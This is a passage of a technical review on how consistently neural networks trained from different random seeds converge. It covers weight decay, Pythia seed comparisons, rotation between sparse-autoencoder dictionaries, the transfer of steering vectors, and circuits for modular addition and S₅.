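The network's parameterisation also matters. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with a product of two matrices, which can express the same functions, SGD drove the layers' contributions to zero without weight decay. They saw a similar collapse in ReLU networks, but their theory covers only small linear networks trained on fresh examples at a constant step size. Its predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the noise varied along different axes. They leave momentum and adaptive optimisers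 such as Adam to future work.

### Task difficulty, width and other penalties

Several other choices affect agreement between runs, and they can increase it at one level while reducing it at another. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. These networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating a sine wave of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from a series of movements. The basic experiments used 50 networks per task, each with 128 neurons, and training stopped once a network reached a fixed error.

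The researchers compared the networks in three ways. For behaviour, they lengthened the trials beyond those in training, usually to double, and measured how much the error varied between networks. For dynamics, they fitted a rule that predicts each network's next hidden state from its recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after the best rotation. For weights, they measured the distance between two recurrent weight matrices after the best reordering of neurons. The table gives the effect on differences between runs:

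| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

The first row supports the contravariance principle, at least for dynamics. Networks that had to remember more channels followed more similar trajectories, even though their weights differed more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the initial random features are less useful for a harder task, so training has to move the weights further.

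They tested this by varying the strength of feature learning, which is how much the networks changed their initial features during training. Stronger feature learning did make the networks' dynamics on the training task more alike and their weights less alike. But it also made their behaviour differ more on trials longer than those used in training, probably because the networks overfitted the training trials.

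Larger networks agreed more at all three levels when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. Without that control, widening a network usually weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied. Wider networks can differ internally in more ways, but training does not necessarily produce those differences. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) describes one way this could happen. In wide image classifiers, the neurons of the last hidden layer split into groups that carry the same information plus independent noise, so the extra neurons mostly repeat existing features. Doimo found these redundant neurons only in regularised networks that had reached zero training error, and did not test whether separate runs agreed.

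The regularisation result is only indirect evidence about weight decay, because Huang and colleagues trained without it. They instead penalised either the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero, or the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values, which reduces the number of independent directions it uses. Both penalties also shrink the weights. The distance between two weight matrices is not adjusted for their overall size, so shrinking the weights would probably reduce it even if the matrices' structure were no more alike. The agreement in dynamics is better evidence, but it did not fully extend to a more conventional comparison of hidden representations, on which the four changes had different effects.

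### Weight decay as a change to the training process

All of this work treats regularisation as a way to choose between solutions. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in modern training and helps by changing how training proceeds.

D'Angelo and colleagues' evidence from image classifiers is a problem for any theory based only on the penalised loss. Some of their runs on CIFAR-10 used the same weight decay but different step sizes in the first half of training. These runs ended with the same training loss and overall weight size, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. They propose that weight decay stops the training loss from falling to zero while the step size is large. The gradients therefore stay noisy, and the noise steers the network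 towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights. On this account, weight decay could still affect which solution a run reaches, but through gradient noise.

Language models are a different case because developers often train them for about one pass over the data. The model rarely sees the same text twice, so it has little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on web text and found almost no gap between training and test loss, even without weight decay. Weight decay nevertheless lowered the final training loss. They attribute this to the effective learning rate:

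effective learning rate = step size / overall size of the weights

Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each training step changes their direction more. A run without weight decay reproduced the whole loss curve of a run with it when the step size was adjusted to give the same effective learning rate. This worked only in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format commonly used to train language models, training without weight decay diverged.

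If weight decay acts mainly as a learning-rate schedule in one-pass training, the minimum-norm theorems are a poor guide to whether two language models will learn similar internal structure. These models would also not be expected to develop the redundancy that Doimo found, because they see each text once and so do not reach zero training error. But matching loss curves do not show that internal structure matches. Yang and Park's networks had nearly equal losses and still differed in ways that affected later learning, so the GPT-2 runs with and without weight decay might also have different internal geometry.

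The two accounts are also compatible. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, studied sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, in small image networks. In one fully connected network, a simple theory predicted that sharpness would settle just below 100, but with enough weight decay it settled near 80. They describe this effect on training as separate from any role weight decay has in selecting features.

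The settings in the GPT-2 experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the starting weights survives. With AdamW, weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − step size × λ) at each step. Over 50,000 steps, with a step size that falls from 0.0006 to 0.00006 along a cosine curve, the product of these factors is about 0.19 for λ = 0.1 and below 0.01 for λ = 0.3. The direct contribution of the starting weights therefore largely fades within one pass, but their indirect influence may persist because they also affected every gradient along the way.

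None of these studies compares the internals of language models across seeds with and without weight decay. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 from three seeds at several strengths of weight decay, but compared only the loss and whether training diverged. By the standard of Shi and colleagues, a controlled test would need at least 58 runs at each strength, with the data and all other settings fixed. It would also need runs without weight decay that have the same effective learning rate. If those runs agreed with one another as closely as the runs with weight decay did, the effective learning rate would explain the agreement without the penalty on large weights.

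## Representations of vision and language models trained from different seeds

Comparisons of whole retrained models began with image classifiers. For *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained a version of the classifier AlexNet four times from different starting weights. All four networks classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test photographs correctly. They then matched each neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared reliably while others had no close counterpart.

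Many of the poor matches became much worse when each neuron could have only one partner. One reason may be that two networks can divide the same subspace among different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, one neuron has no partner. One-to-one matches were strongest in the first convolutional layer and weakest in the fourth of five.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar search on five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With tens of thousands of candidates some high correlations will occur by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

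excess correlation = average best match among real neurons − average best match among randomly rotated axes

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though it says no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or just over 1%. The share was similar in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 small.

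Most universal neurons have a clear meaning. Some respond to a single letter, one responds to medical text, and another lowers the probability of numbers that look like years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing universal neurons significantly raises the model's loss, and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages of training.

One-to-one matching misses features that are spread over many neurons, so the low percentages do not mean that the rest of each network is unique.

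### Fifty runs of Pythia

Five runs are too few to show how often training goes wrong. *PolyPythias* added 45 new runs to the Pythia family, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the originals, this makes ten seeds per size. Every run trained for 143,000 steps with the same settings and the same 300 billion tokens of text. The team released 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each run. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order and packing of the documents, so these runs cannot separate the two effects.

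At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same for nearly all seeds, but the models often chose different answers. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and then stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a test with four evenly used options, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The team suspects that the early peak occurs because all the models initially favour the same wrong answers, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

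*PolyPythias* examines internal structure with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech or sentiment from a model's representations. On seven properties, the probes improved along nearly the same path for every seed, starting around step 1,000 and levelling off near step 10,000. This shows that the properties were about equally easy to read in every model, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that representations remain similar across seeds. Each model had its own probes, so a property could lie along unrelated directions in two models and still be equally easy to read. *PolyPythias* also measured how far the probes' directions turned between successive checkpoints, but this tracks change within a single run and doesn't compare runs.

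Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. To find out why, the team computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers entered the third state too early, never reached the fourth by the normal route, and later fell back to an earlier state as their performance dropped sharply.

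The weights of the outliers looked abnormal long before accuracy dropped. This had limited value as an early warning, because reliably predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Those predictions were also based on only ten runs, two of them extreme. Both failures occurred at the largest model size, but two cases are too few to conclude that larger models fail more often.

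### How the outputs converge and diverge

Kappa records only which answer a model prefers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models assign to the next token. Their measure is

convergence = −(average KL divergence between two seeds' next-token probabilities)

where the average covers pairs of seeds and contexts. Zero means perfect agreement, and lower values mean more disagreement. They used five seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens of text from outside the training set, and found four phases:

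| Phase | Training steps | What the models predict | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Every token about equally likely | Almost constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Common tokens, whatever the context | Rises steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that fit the context | Falls steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Tokens that fit the context, with better use of distant text | Rises slowly in larger models |

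In the third phase, the models move apart even though their loss falls throughout training. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "cat", "dog" and "lorry", and the right next word is "cat". Two untrained models each give every word a probability of one-third. Later, one model gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The loss of both models has fallen from 1.10 to 0.51, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.22.

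Reconvergence begins at about the time induction heads form. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because Pythia's step size stops rising at about the same time, around step 2,000.

Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started. The five seeds at the largest size included seed 3, one of the two outliers in *PolyPythias*. An unusual run would normally reduce agreement, so seed 3 is unlikely to explain why the largest models agreed more.

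Agreement varied widely between words, which the averages do not show. Models trained from different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more after training than before. These results concern only outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues' proof shows that even very similar outputs would not guarantee similar representations.

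### Attention heads and the residual stream

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared the internals of retrained language models. They studied 26 GPT-style designs, training each smaller design 50 times and each twelve-layer design five times. For each attention head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another run, judging similarity by attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier one.

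In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Because attention weights are never negative, even unrelated heads score above zero, so 0.70 is a weaker match than it may sound. In the deeper designs, the least stable layer was near the middle. This pattern somewhat resembles the results of Li and colleagues, who found weaker matches past the first layers of their image classifiers.

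These experiments also come closest to isolating the effect of weight decay in language models. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. AdamW made the heads match clearly better in the eight- and twelve-layer models and barely changed how well the models predicted text. But the study didn't include Adam runs with the same effective learning rate as the AdamW runs, so the penalty may not be the reason for the better match.

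The residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, was more similar across runs than the heads were, but this comparison is rough because the residual stream was scored with CKA and the heads by their attention patterns. AdamW made little difference to the residual stream's CKA score, even though weight decay increased CKA in linear autoencoders by removing uneven stretches. Perhaps something else already limits stretching in the residual stream.

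Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, describe a likely candidate. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream h, it usually normalises it to a standard length. One common version computes

√d × h / (length of h)

where d is the number of dimensions. Suppose someone doubled the first entry of every h and asked the next set of weights to compensate. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same as before after normalisation, so the weights must leave them alone. A linear map that leaves both alone must leave every point alone, yet (1, 1) now comes out differently and needs correcting. No set of weights can therefore undo the stretch. The only changes of coordinates that the next weights can undo exactly are rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform change of scale.

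Normalisation therefore fixes the angles within each model even without weight decay. Two models can still have different angles, because two runs learn somewhat different functions. Murphy and Brostow also found that a rotation related models about as well when they replaced the normalisation in an image classifier with another operation, so normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

### One dictionary, two seeds

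CKA ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't show how the axes of two residual streams are related. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026), the independent researcher Jordan McCann tried to find the exact relation. McCann used nine seeds of the 70-million-weight Pythia and a toy transformer with 104,448 weights that checks sequences of nested brackets. Five toy runs shared frozen input and output weights, and another five shared no weights.

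McCann first trained a sparse autoencoder on each seed's residual stream. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder reconstructs the residual stream's activity from the latents' directions. Almost every direction learned from one seed closely matched a direction learned from another. Researchers often treat such matches as evidence that two models have learned the same features.

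The next test was to run one seed's autoencoder on another seed's activity and compute

explained variance = 1 − (squared reconstruction error / variance of the activity)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the average activity scores 0. The borrowed autoencoder scored below zero at every internal site in the toy model and in most of Pythia. McCann then used Procrustes alignment to fit one rotation between the two seeds' activity, applied it, and ran the same autoencoder again without retraining. Reconstruction now worked well:

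| | Toy model, shared input and output weights | Pythia, 70 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with a partner of cosine similarity above 0.5 | At least 98% at late sites | At least 99% in intermediate layers |
| Average similarity of best partners | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Explained variance on another seed | Below 0 at internal sites | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
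| Correlation of each latent's activity between seeds | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| The same correlation after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

In the toy model, the rotation brought explained variance to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own seed. This recovery did not depend on the shared weights, since the five fully independent toy runs reached 0.965 to 0.987. The recovery was less complete in Pythia.

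However, one of McCann's controls weakens the case that the features are the same. When the toy autoencoder received random noise with the same average and covariance (how strongly activity varies along each direction) as real activity, it still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. The autoencoder can therefore reconstruct noise with these statistics almost as well as real activity. Successful reconstruction after rotation shows that the two seeds' activity has a similar overall shape, but it is much weaker evidence that they have the same individual features.

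The last two rows of the table test the features more directly, because equivalent latents should respond to the same inputs. A single rotation accounts for much of the difference between seeds but leaves a substantial part unexplained. Even after rotation, only 15% to 51% of latents in Pythia, depending on the layer, reached a correlation above 0.5. In the toy model, a latent's correlation with itself was at least 0.96.

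The axes of a model's representations can change even within a single training run. McCann found that an autoencoder trained on a Pythia model at step 3,000 failed on the same model at step 143,000, with an explained variance of −0.86. Applying a rotation raised this to 0.73. The comparison covered only one seed and one layer.

### Why the directions seemed to match

The close match between dictionaries is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between seeds. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree and only the encoders read from rotated axes. But a decoder has to reconstruct the activations, so if two seeds' activations differ by a random rotation, their decoder directions should differ by the same rotation and look unrelated until one set is rotated onto the other.

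Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.04, in magnitude. A dictionary eight times as large as the space has 4,096 directions, and the best match among that many random directions would have a similarity of about 0.16. The average similarity in Pythia was above 0.9, so chance matches in a large dictionary cannot explain it.

The dictionaries may match because the autoencoders began training from the same random directions, regardless of what the two language models had learned. Programs often reuse a seed, and a dictionary this large may be able to reconstruct the models' activations without moving most of its directions far. A less likely explanation is that the language models from all the seeds share a few very strong directions and most latents point largely along them. A test of the whole rotation could easily miss these few shared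 directions.

Simple experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the match comes from a shared initialization, it should disappear when each autoencoder is given its own seed. If the strongest directions cause the match, it should disappear when they are removed. The rotation explanation also predicts that directions from independent autoencoders will match poorly at first and much better after rotation.

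### Whether the rotation is uniformly random

McCann also claims that the rotation between seeds is uniformly random, meaning that every possible rotation is equally likely. One check measures how far the fitted rotation R is from the identity matrix:

distance = √(2d − 2 × trace of R)

The trace, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, is close to zero for a random rotation, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 in Pythia's 512 dimensions. The measured distance averaged 31.99 over 56 combinations of seed pair and layer.

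Another check uses the angles through which R turns different planes of the space. For a uniformly random rotation in many dimensions, these angles are spread almost evenly around the circle. The angles in Pythia closely fitted the expected distribution, with a p-value of 1.000 on a standard statistical test. McCann also looked for the reordering of axes closest to R. It was only about 7% closer to R than the identity was, as expected for a random matrix, so the seeds do not simply have the same axes in a different order.

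These results rule out a small rotation and a plain reordering, but they do not prove uniform randomness. A matrix that moves every axis into the place of the next one is completely regular, yet it would pass the first two checks because its distance from the identity is exactly 32 and its angles are perfectly even. The third check excludes this matrix but not every other structured one. The p-value is also hard to interpret, because the test assumes independent observations, but the angles of one random rotation are more evenly spaced than independent draws.

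There is still good reason to expect the rotation to be close to uniformly random. Starting weights normally have no preferred direction in the residual stream, and plain gradient descent would not introduce one if the network's design had none. Adam might, because it adjusts the step for each weight separately. A mostly random rotation with a few preferred axes would fit both McCann's data and this reasoning.

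### Moving steering vectors between seeds

If models trained from different seeds have different axes, a direction found in one should not work in another. McCann tested this with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. McCann made each vector by averaging a model's activity on one group of inputs, such as positive sentences, and subtracting the average on a contrasting group. McCann then added the vectors, without rotating them, to models trained from other seeds.

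In the toy models with shared output weights, the vector for the depth of nested brackets worked about as well in other seeds as in its own. The vector for invalid sequences needed roughly four times the dose in other seeds. The vector for closing brackets reduced accuracy in other seeds at a dose that had no effect in its own. McCann argues that the shared output weights kept the depth direction in place, while the direction for closing brackets was free to rotate.

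The Pythia models trained from different seeds shared no weights. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, each taken from one model, changed the outputs of the other models 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original model. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure was the KL divergence between outputs with and without the vector, which shows how much the outputs changed and not whether, for example, the sentiment became more positive or more negative. A vector pointing in an arbitrary direction might change the outputs just as much.

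McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in a model trained from another seed, but the experiments used only unrotated vectors. These experiments support the claim that directions do not transfer unchanged, but they don't test whether a single rotation would make them transfer.

The best evidence so far comes from models that differ in more than their seed. For thousands of words, Murphy and Brostow calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one language model's directions to another's, then applied it to the directions for 300 other words. The models came from five families and had roughly one to 14 billion weights, far more than McCann's models.

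A good steering vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow therefore rotated a vector from one model into another and compared its side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78, while a rotation fitted to shuffled words scored about zero. A rotation was therefore enough to transfer most of what a linear map could.

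However, between language models and image classifiers trained without text, rotated vectors had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Even the best linear map reached 23% to 27%.

*Atlas-Alignment* (2025) also found that rotation was the best of several ways to move steering vectors between different language models. On average, the rotated vectors scored 5.6 points below the receiving model's own vectors on a measure of how faithfully they produced the intended concept. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) gives a mathematical reason for such results. If two models produce nearly the same inner products between their representations, some rotation or reflection must align them closely. Two seeds differ only by a rotation or reflection exactly when their Gram matrices, which contain these inner products, agree. Bali and colleagues found that residual streams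 have relatively high CKA across seeds, which also suggests that their Gram matrices are similar.

No other group appears to have repeated or disputed McCann's experiment. Murphy and Brostow cite it but did not compare models that differ only in their seed, and they took their vectors from the models' output words rather than from sparse autoencoders. McCann's largest models had 70 million weights, and it is unknown whether the result holds in models with billions. A partial test would take little compute, because ten seeds of the 410-million-weight Pythia are already public. They include the two outliers, so the test could also show whether a rotation still relates two runs when training has gone wrong in one of them.

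## Whether retrained networks use the same circuits

Two separately trained networks could represent features along unrelated directions and still reach an answer by the same steps. Checking this requires knowing the steps, which researchers have worked out in detail for only a few tasks. The most studied is modular addition, the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, in which 8 + 7 gives 3.

### How a small network adds

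The circles on which networks place the numbers can have different frequencies. If there are p numbers, a circle of frequency k puts the number a at the point

(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

An ordinary clock has p = 12 and frequency k = 1. With k = 5, the number 1 would sit at five o'clock, 2 at ten o'clock and 3 at three o'clock.

The clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. These add up to 450 degrees, or 90 after subtracting a full turn, which is three o'clock. Adding angles in coordinates requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and attention can compute these products.

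Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described the pizza algorithm, which uses midpoints instead and needs no multiplication. On a clock face, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies towards half past seven, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, towards half past one. Both pairs add up to 3 modulo 12, as does every other pair whose midpoint is on that line through the centre. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and it can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum.

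Networks get around such problems by using several frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a trained pizza network, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%. Extra frequencies also widen the gap between the right answer's score and those of its neighbours. With 59 numbers and frequency 1 alone, the cosine formula from the first section gives the right answer a score of 1 and the numbers next to it 0.994. With frequencies 3, 15 and 17, which the pizza network learned, the right answer scores 3 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 1.94.

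### Why the frequencies vary

The frequencies a network uses vary with the seed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, four transformers learned addition modulo 113 from different seeds. One used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, another 19, 25, 33 and 56, a third 43, 49, 52 and 53, and the last 11, 12 and 18. Only one of the 56 possible frequencies appears in more than one network. Random choice would produce about 1.3 such repeats on average, so these runs give no evidence that some frequencies are more likely to be learned than others.

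The task gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. Multiplying every number by 17 modulo 59 keeps correct sums correct, since 17a + 17b = 17(a + b), and this renaming turns frequency 17 into frequency 1. When the modulus is prime, some renaming of this kind turns any frequency into any other. McCracken and colleagues used this method to compare neurons from networks of different designs, and the neurons' responses looked alike after renaming.

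In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced each neuron's final frequency to its starting weights. These random weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. During training, each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its initial strength and on how well the neuron's input and output waves line up. The frequency with the best start grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron. The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input, but He and colleagues also saw single-frequency neurons in ReLU networks.

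Which frequency each neuron learns matters less in a very wide network. When He and colleagues used 512 neurons for addition modulo 23, which has only 11 frequencies, the neurons covered all of them. Individual neurons would differ between two such networks, but the overall mix of neurons would be much the same. In the idealised case, where each frequency has the same number of neurons and their phases are evenly spread, the output doesn't depend on which neurons learned which frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with learned number encodings or more layers use far fewer frequencies, so the set of frequencies can differ much more between runs.

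### Whether the clock and the pizza are really different

Zhong and colleagues could change which of the two algorithms networks learned by adjusting a setting that blends ordinary attention with constant attention. Most networks learned the pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the clock algorithm when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. To tell the two apart, they checked whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs, as it should in pizza networks because the pizza algorithm handles opposite numbers poorly.

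Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. They start from the finding that the total entering a first-layer neuron, before ReLU, is approximately

cos(2πka/p + φ) + cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

If the two phases φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the layer receives only the sum of the two positions on the circle, which carries the same information as the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the layer keeps both positions, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

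Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases nearly always matched in both the supposed clock design and the pizza design. In a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in one group of neurons, and the inputs formed the disc associated with the pizza design. Only a design that received the two encodings side by side, without adding them, formed a torus. The disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all four designs as versions of one solution.

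This removes the best-known counterexample to universality but leaves some of the older evidence unexplained. Zhong and colleagues' example pizza and clock networks scored 0.17 and 0.85, respectively, on a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between the inputs. Two networks can have similar first layers but process the outputs of those layers differently in later steps.

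The circular layout may also be less universal than *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) suggests in calling it a robust regularity across seven studies. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their test for circular encodings, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. The true share could be higher, because the strict test would probably reject a network that mixed two circles in the same dimensions.

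### Networks that combine rearrangements

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining any two members of a set into a third. A harder example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Irreducible representations, or irreps, play the role here that frequencies play in modular addition. An irrep assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices matches combining rearrangements. ("Representation" here does not mean a layer's activations.) The simplest useful irrep is the sign irrep, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps.

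*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and compare the product with each candidate answer. Of 50 networks trained on S₅ with different seeds, most learned two irreps, typically the sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep. Others learned different irreps or more of them, and none learned the six-dimensional one. The paper concluded that its evidence supported weak universality, in which all networks use circuits from one family, but not strong universality, in which they all learn the same circuits.

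Later work has revised both the algorithm and the idea that the choice is arbitrary. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and reported a different algorithm, built from subgroups of the rearrangements. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both earlier descriptions fit the individual neurons in every network it examined, but neither explains how the neurons combine.

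In Wu and colleagues' account, the irrep's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, and a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. The standard irrep has five vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons. Another four-dimensional irrep, which also flips the sign for odd rearrangements, has ten vectors and needs at least 100. This would explain why the networks trained from the 50 seeds learned the standard irrep much more often. Among the other irreps, the networks also learned those with fewer vectors more often.

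Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network without trying every input. A wrong or incomplete explanation gives a poor guarantee. They trained 100 networks on S₅, and brute-force checking showed an average accuracy of 100%. The program guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. Many of these networks visibly departed from the proposed circuit, and one group of them also had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. Runs with the same design and near-perfect behaviour therefore shared the same single-neuron properties but often not the complete circuit.

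More recent evidence points to stronger agreement between runs on which irrep they use. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training that two irreps tie as the smallest that suffice for S₅. All 20 of their seeds settled on the same one, regardless of which one the starting weights slightly favoured. The starting encodings normally have about 13% of their squared size in each irrep's subspace. But raising this to 18% for the other irrep made all five runs settle on it instead.

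Jeong and colleagues do not know why the networks learn one irrep rather than the other by default. One possible reason is that it uses fewer neurons, since it is the irrep in the circuits that Stander and colleagues described. Small weights are a less likely reason, because *A Toy Model of Universality* reports that the other irrep performs better for the same overall weight size. All 20 seeds used the same split of the data into training and test pairs, so the default might not hold for other splits.

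### Weight decay and the late switch to a general rule

On these tasks, a network often memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. Jeong and colleagues' networks fitted all their training pairs by step 400 but typically took until step 64,050 to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs. The fastest run took 27,600 steps and the slowest 160,500. If a developer stopped all the runs at step 64,050, about half the networks would have learned the general rule. Comparing their circuits at that point would make the networks look more different than they eventually become.

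Without weight decay, ordinary training had not learned the general rule after 100,000 steps. A study by He and colleagues examined how weight decay brings about the switch to the general rule in modular addition. At first the network reduces its loss by letting all the frequencies in each neuron grow, which fits the training pairs but not new ones. Weight decay then shrinks the weaker frequencies while the strongest one keeps growing, and the test loss falls sharply. In the last stage, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to perfect.

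Weight decay helps separate training runs learn the same rule, but the details can still differ. It removes all but one frequency from each neuron, and the starting weights largely determine which frequency remains.

Networks can also learn the general rule without weight decay. *A Toy Model of Universality* reports the same late switch with dropout. Jeong and colleagues restricted networks' encodings to the winning irrep's subspace, and all five networks trained this way without weight decay learned the rule by step 200. Weight decay therefore matters mainly for getting the network to that subspace. The long delay between memorisation and generalisation also depends on the training method, since the two happened almost together with small random batches.

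### Circuits in language models

Nobody can fully explain how a language model works, so researchers who compare models trained from different seeds study narrow behaviours. A common test is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A circuit for this task is a set of attention heads and other components that finds the name that appears only once.

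Tigges and colleagues compared such circuits in 2024 across Pythia models of different sizes and at different points in training. According to Biderman and colleagues, the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, but the specific components that carried them out could change. This suggests that a description of a circuit's algorithm will remain accurate longer than a list of its heads. However, the comparison was across sizes and checkpoints, and separate training runs of one size could vary in other ways. Bali and colleagues found that individual heads match least well across seeds in the middle layers, but a poor match between heads does not show that the algorithm has changed.

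### A test for a shared interpretation

Comparing the algorithms of two networks normally requires working out both first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without describing it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

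The test first makes variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task. These variants should still use the same algorithm. It then checks whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear map relates them better. After n rounds, each with one comparison per model, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

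where s counts how often a model was closer to its own variant. If this happens half the time, s = n and the score is 1, so the comparison cannot tell the two models apart. If it happens every time, s = 2n and the score is 0.

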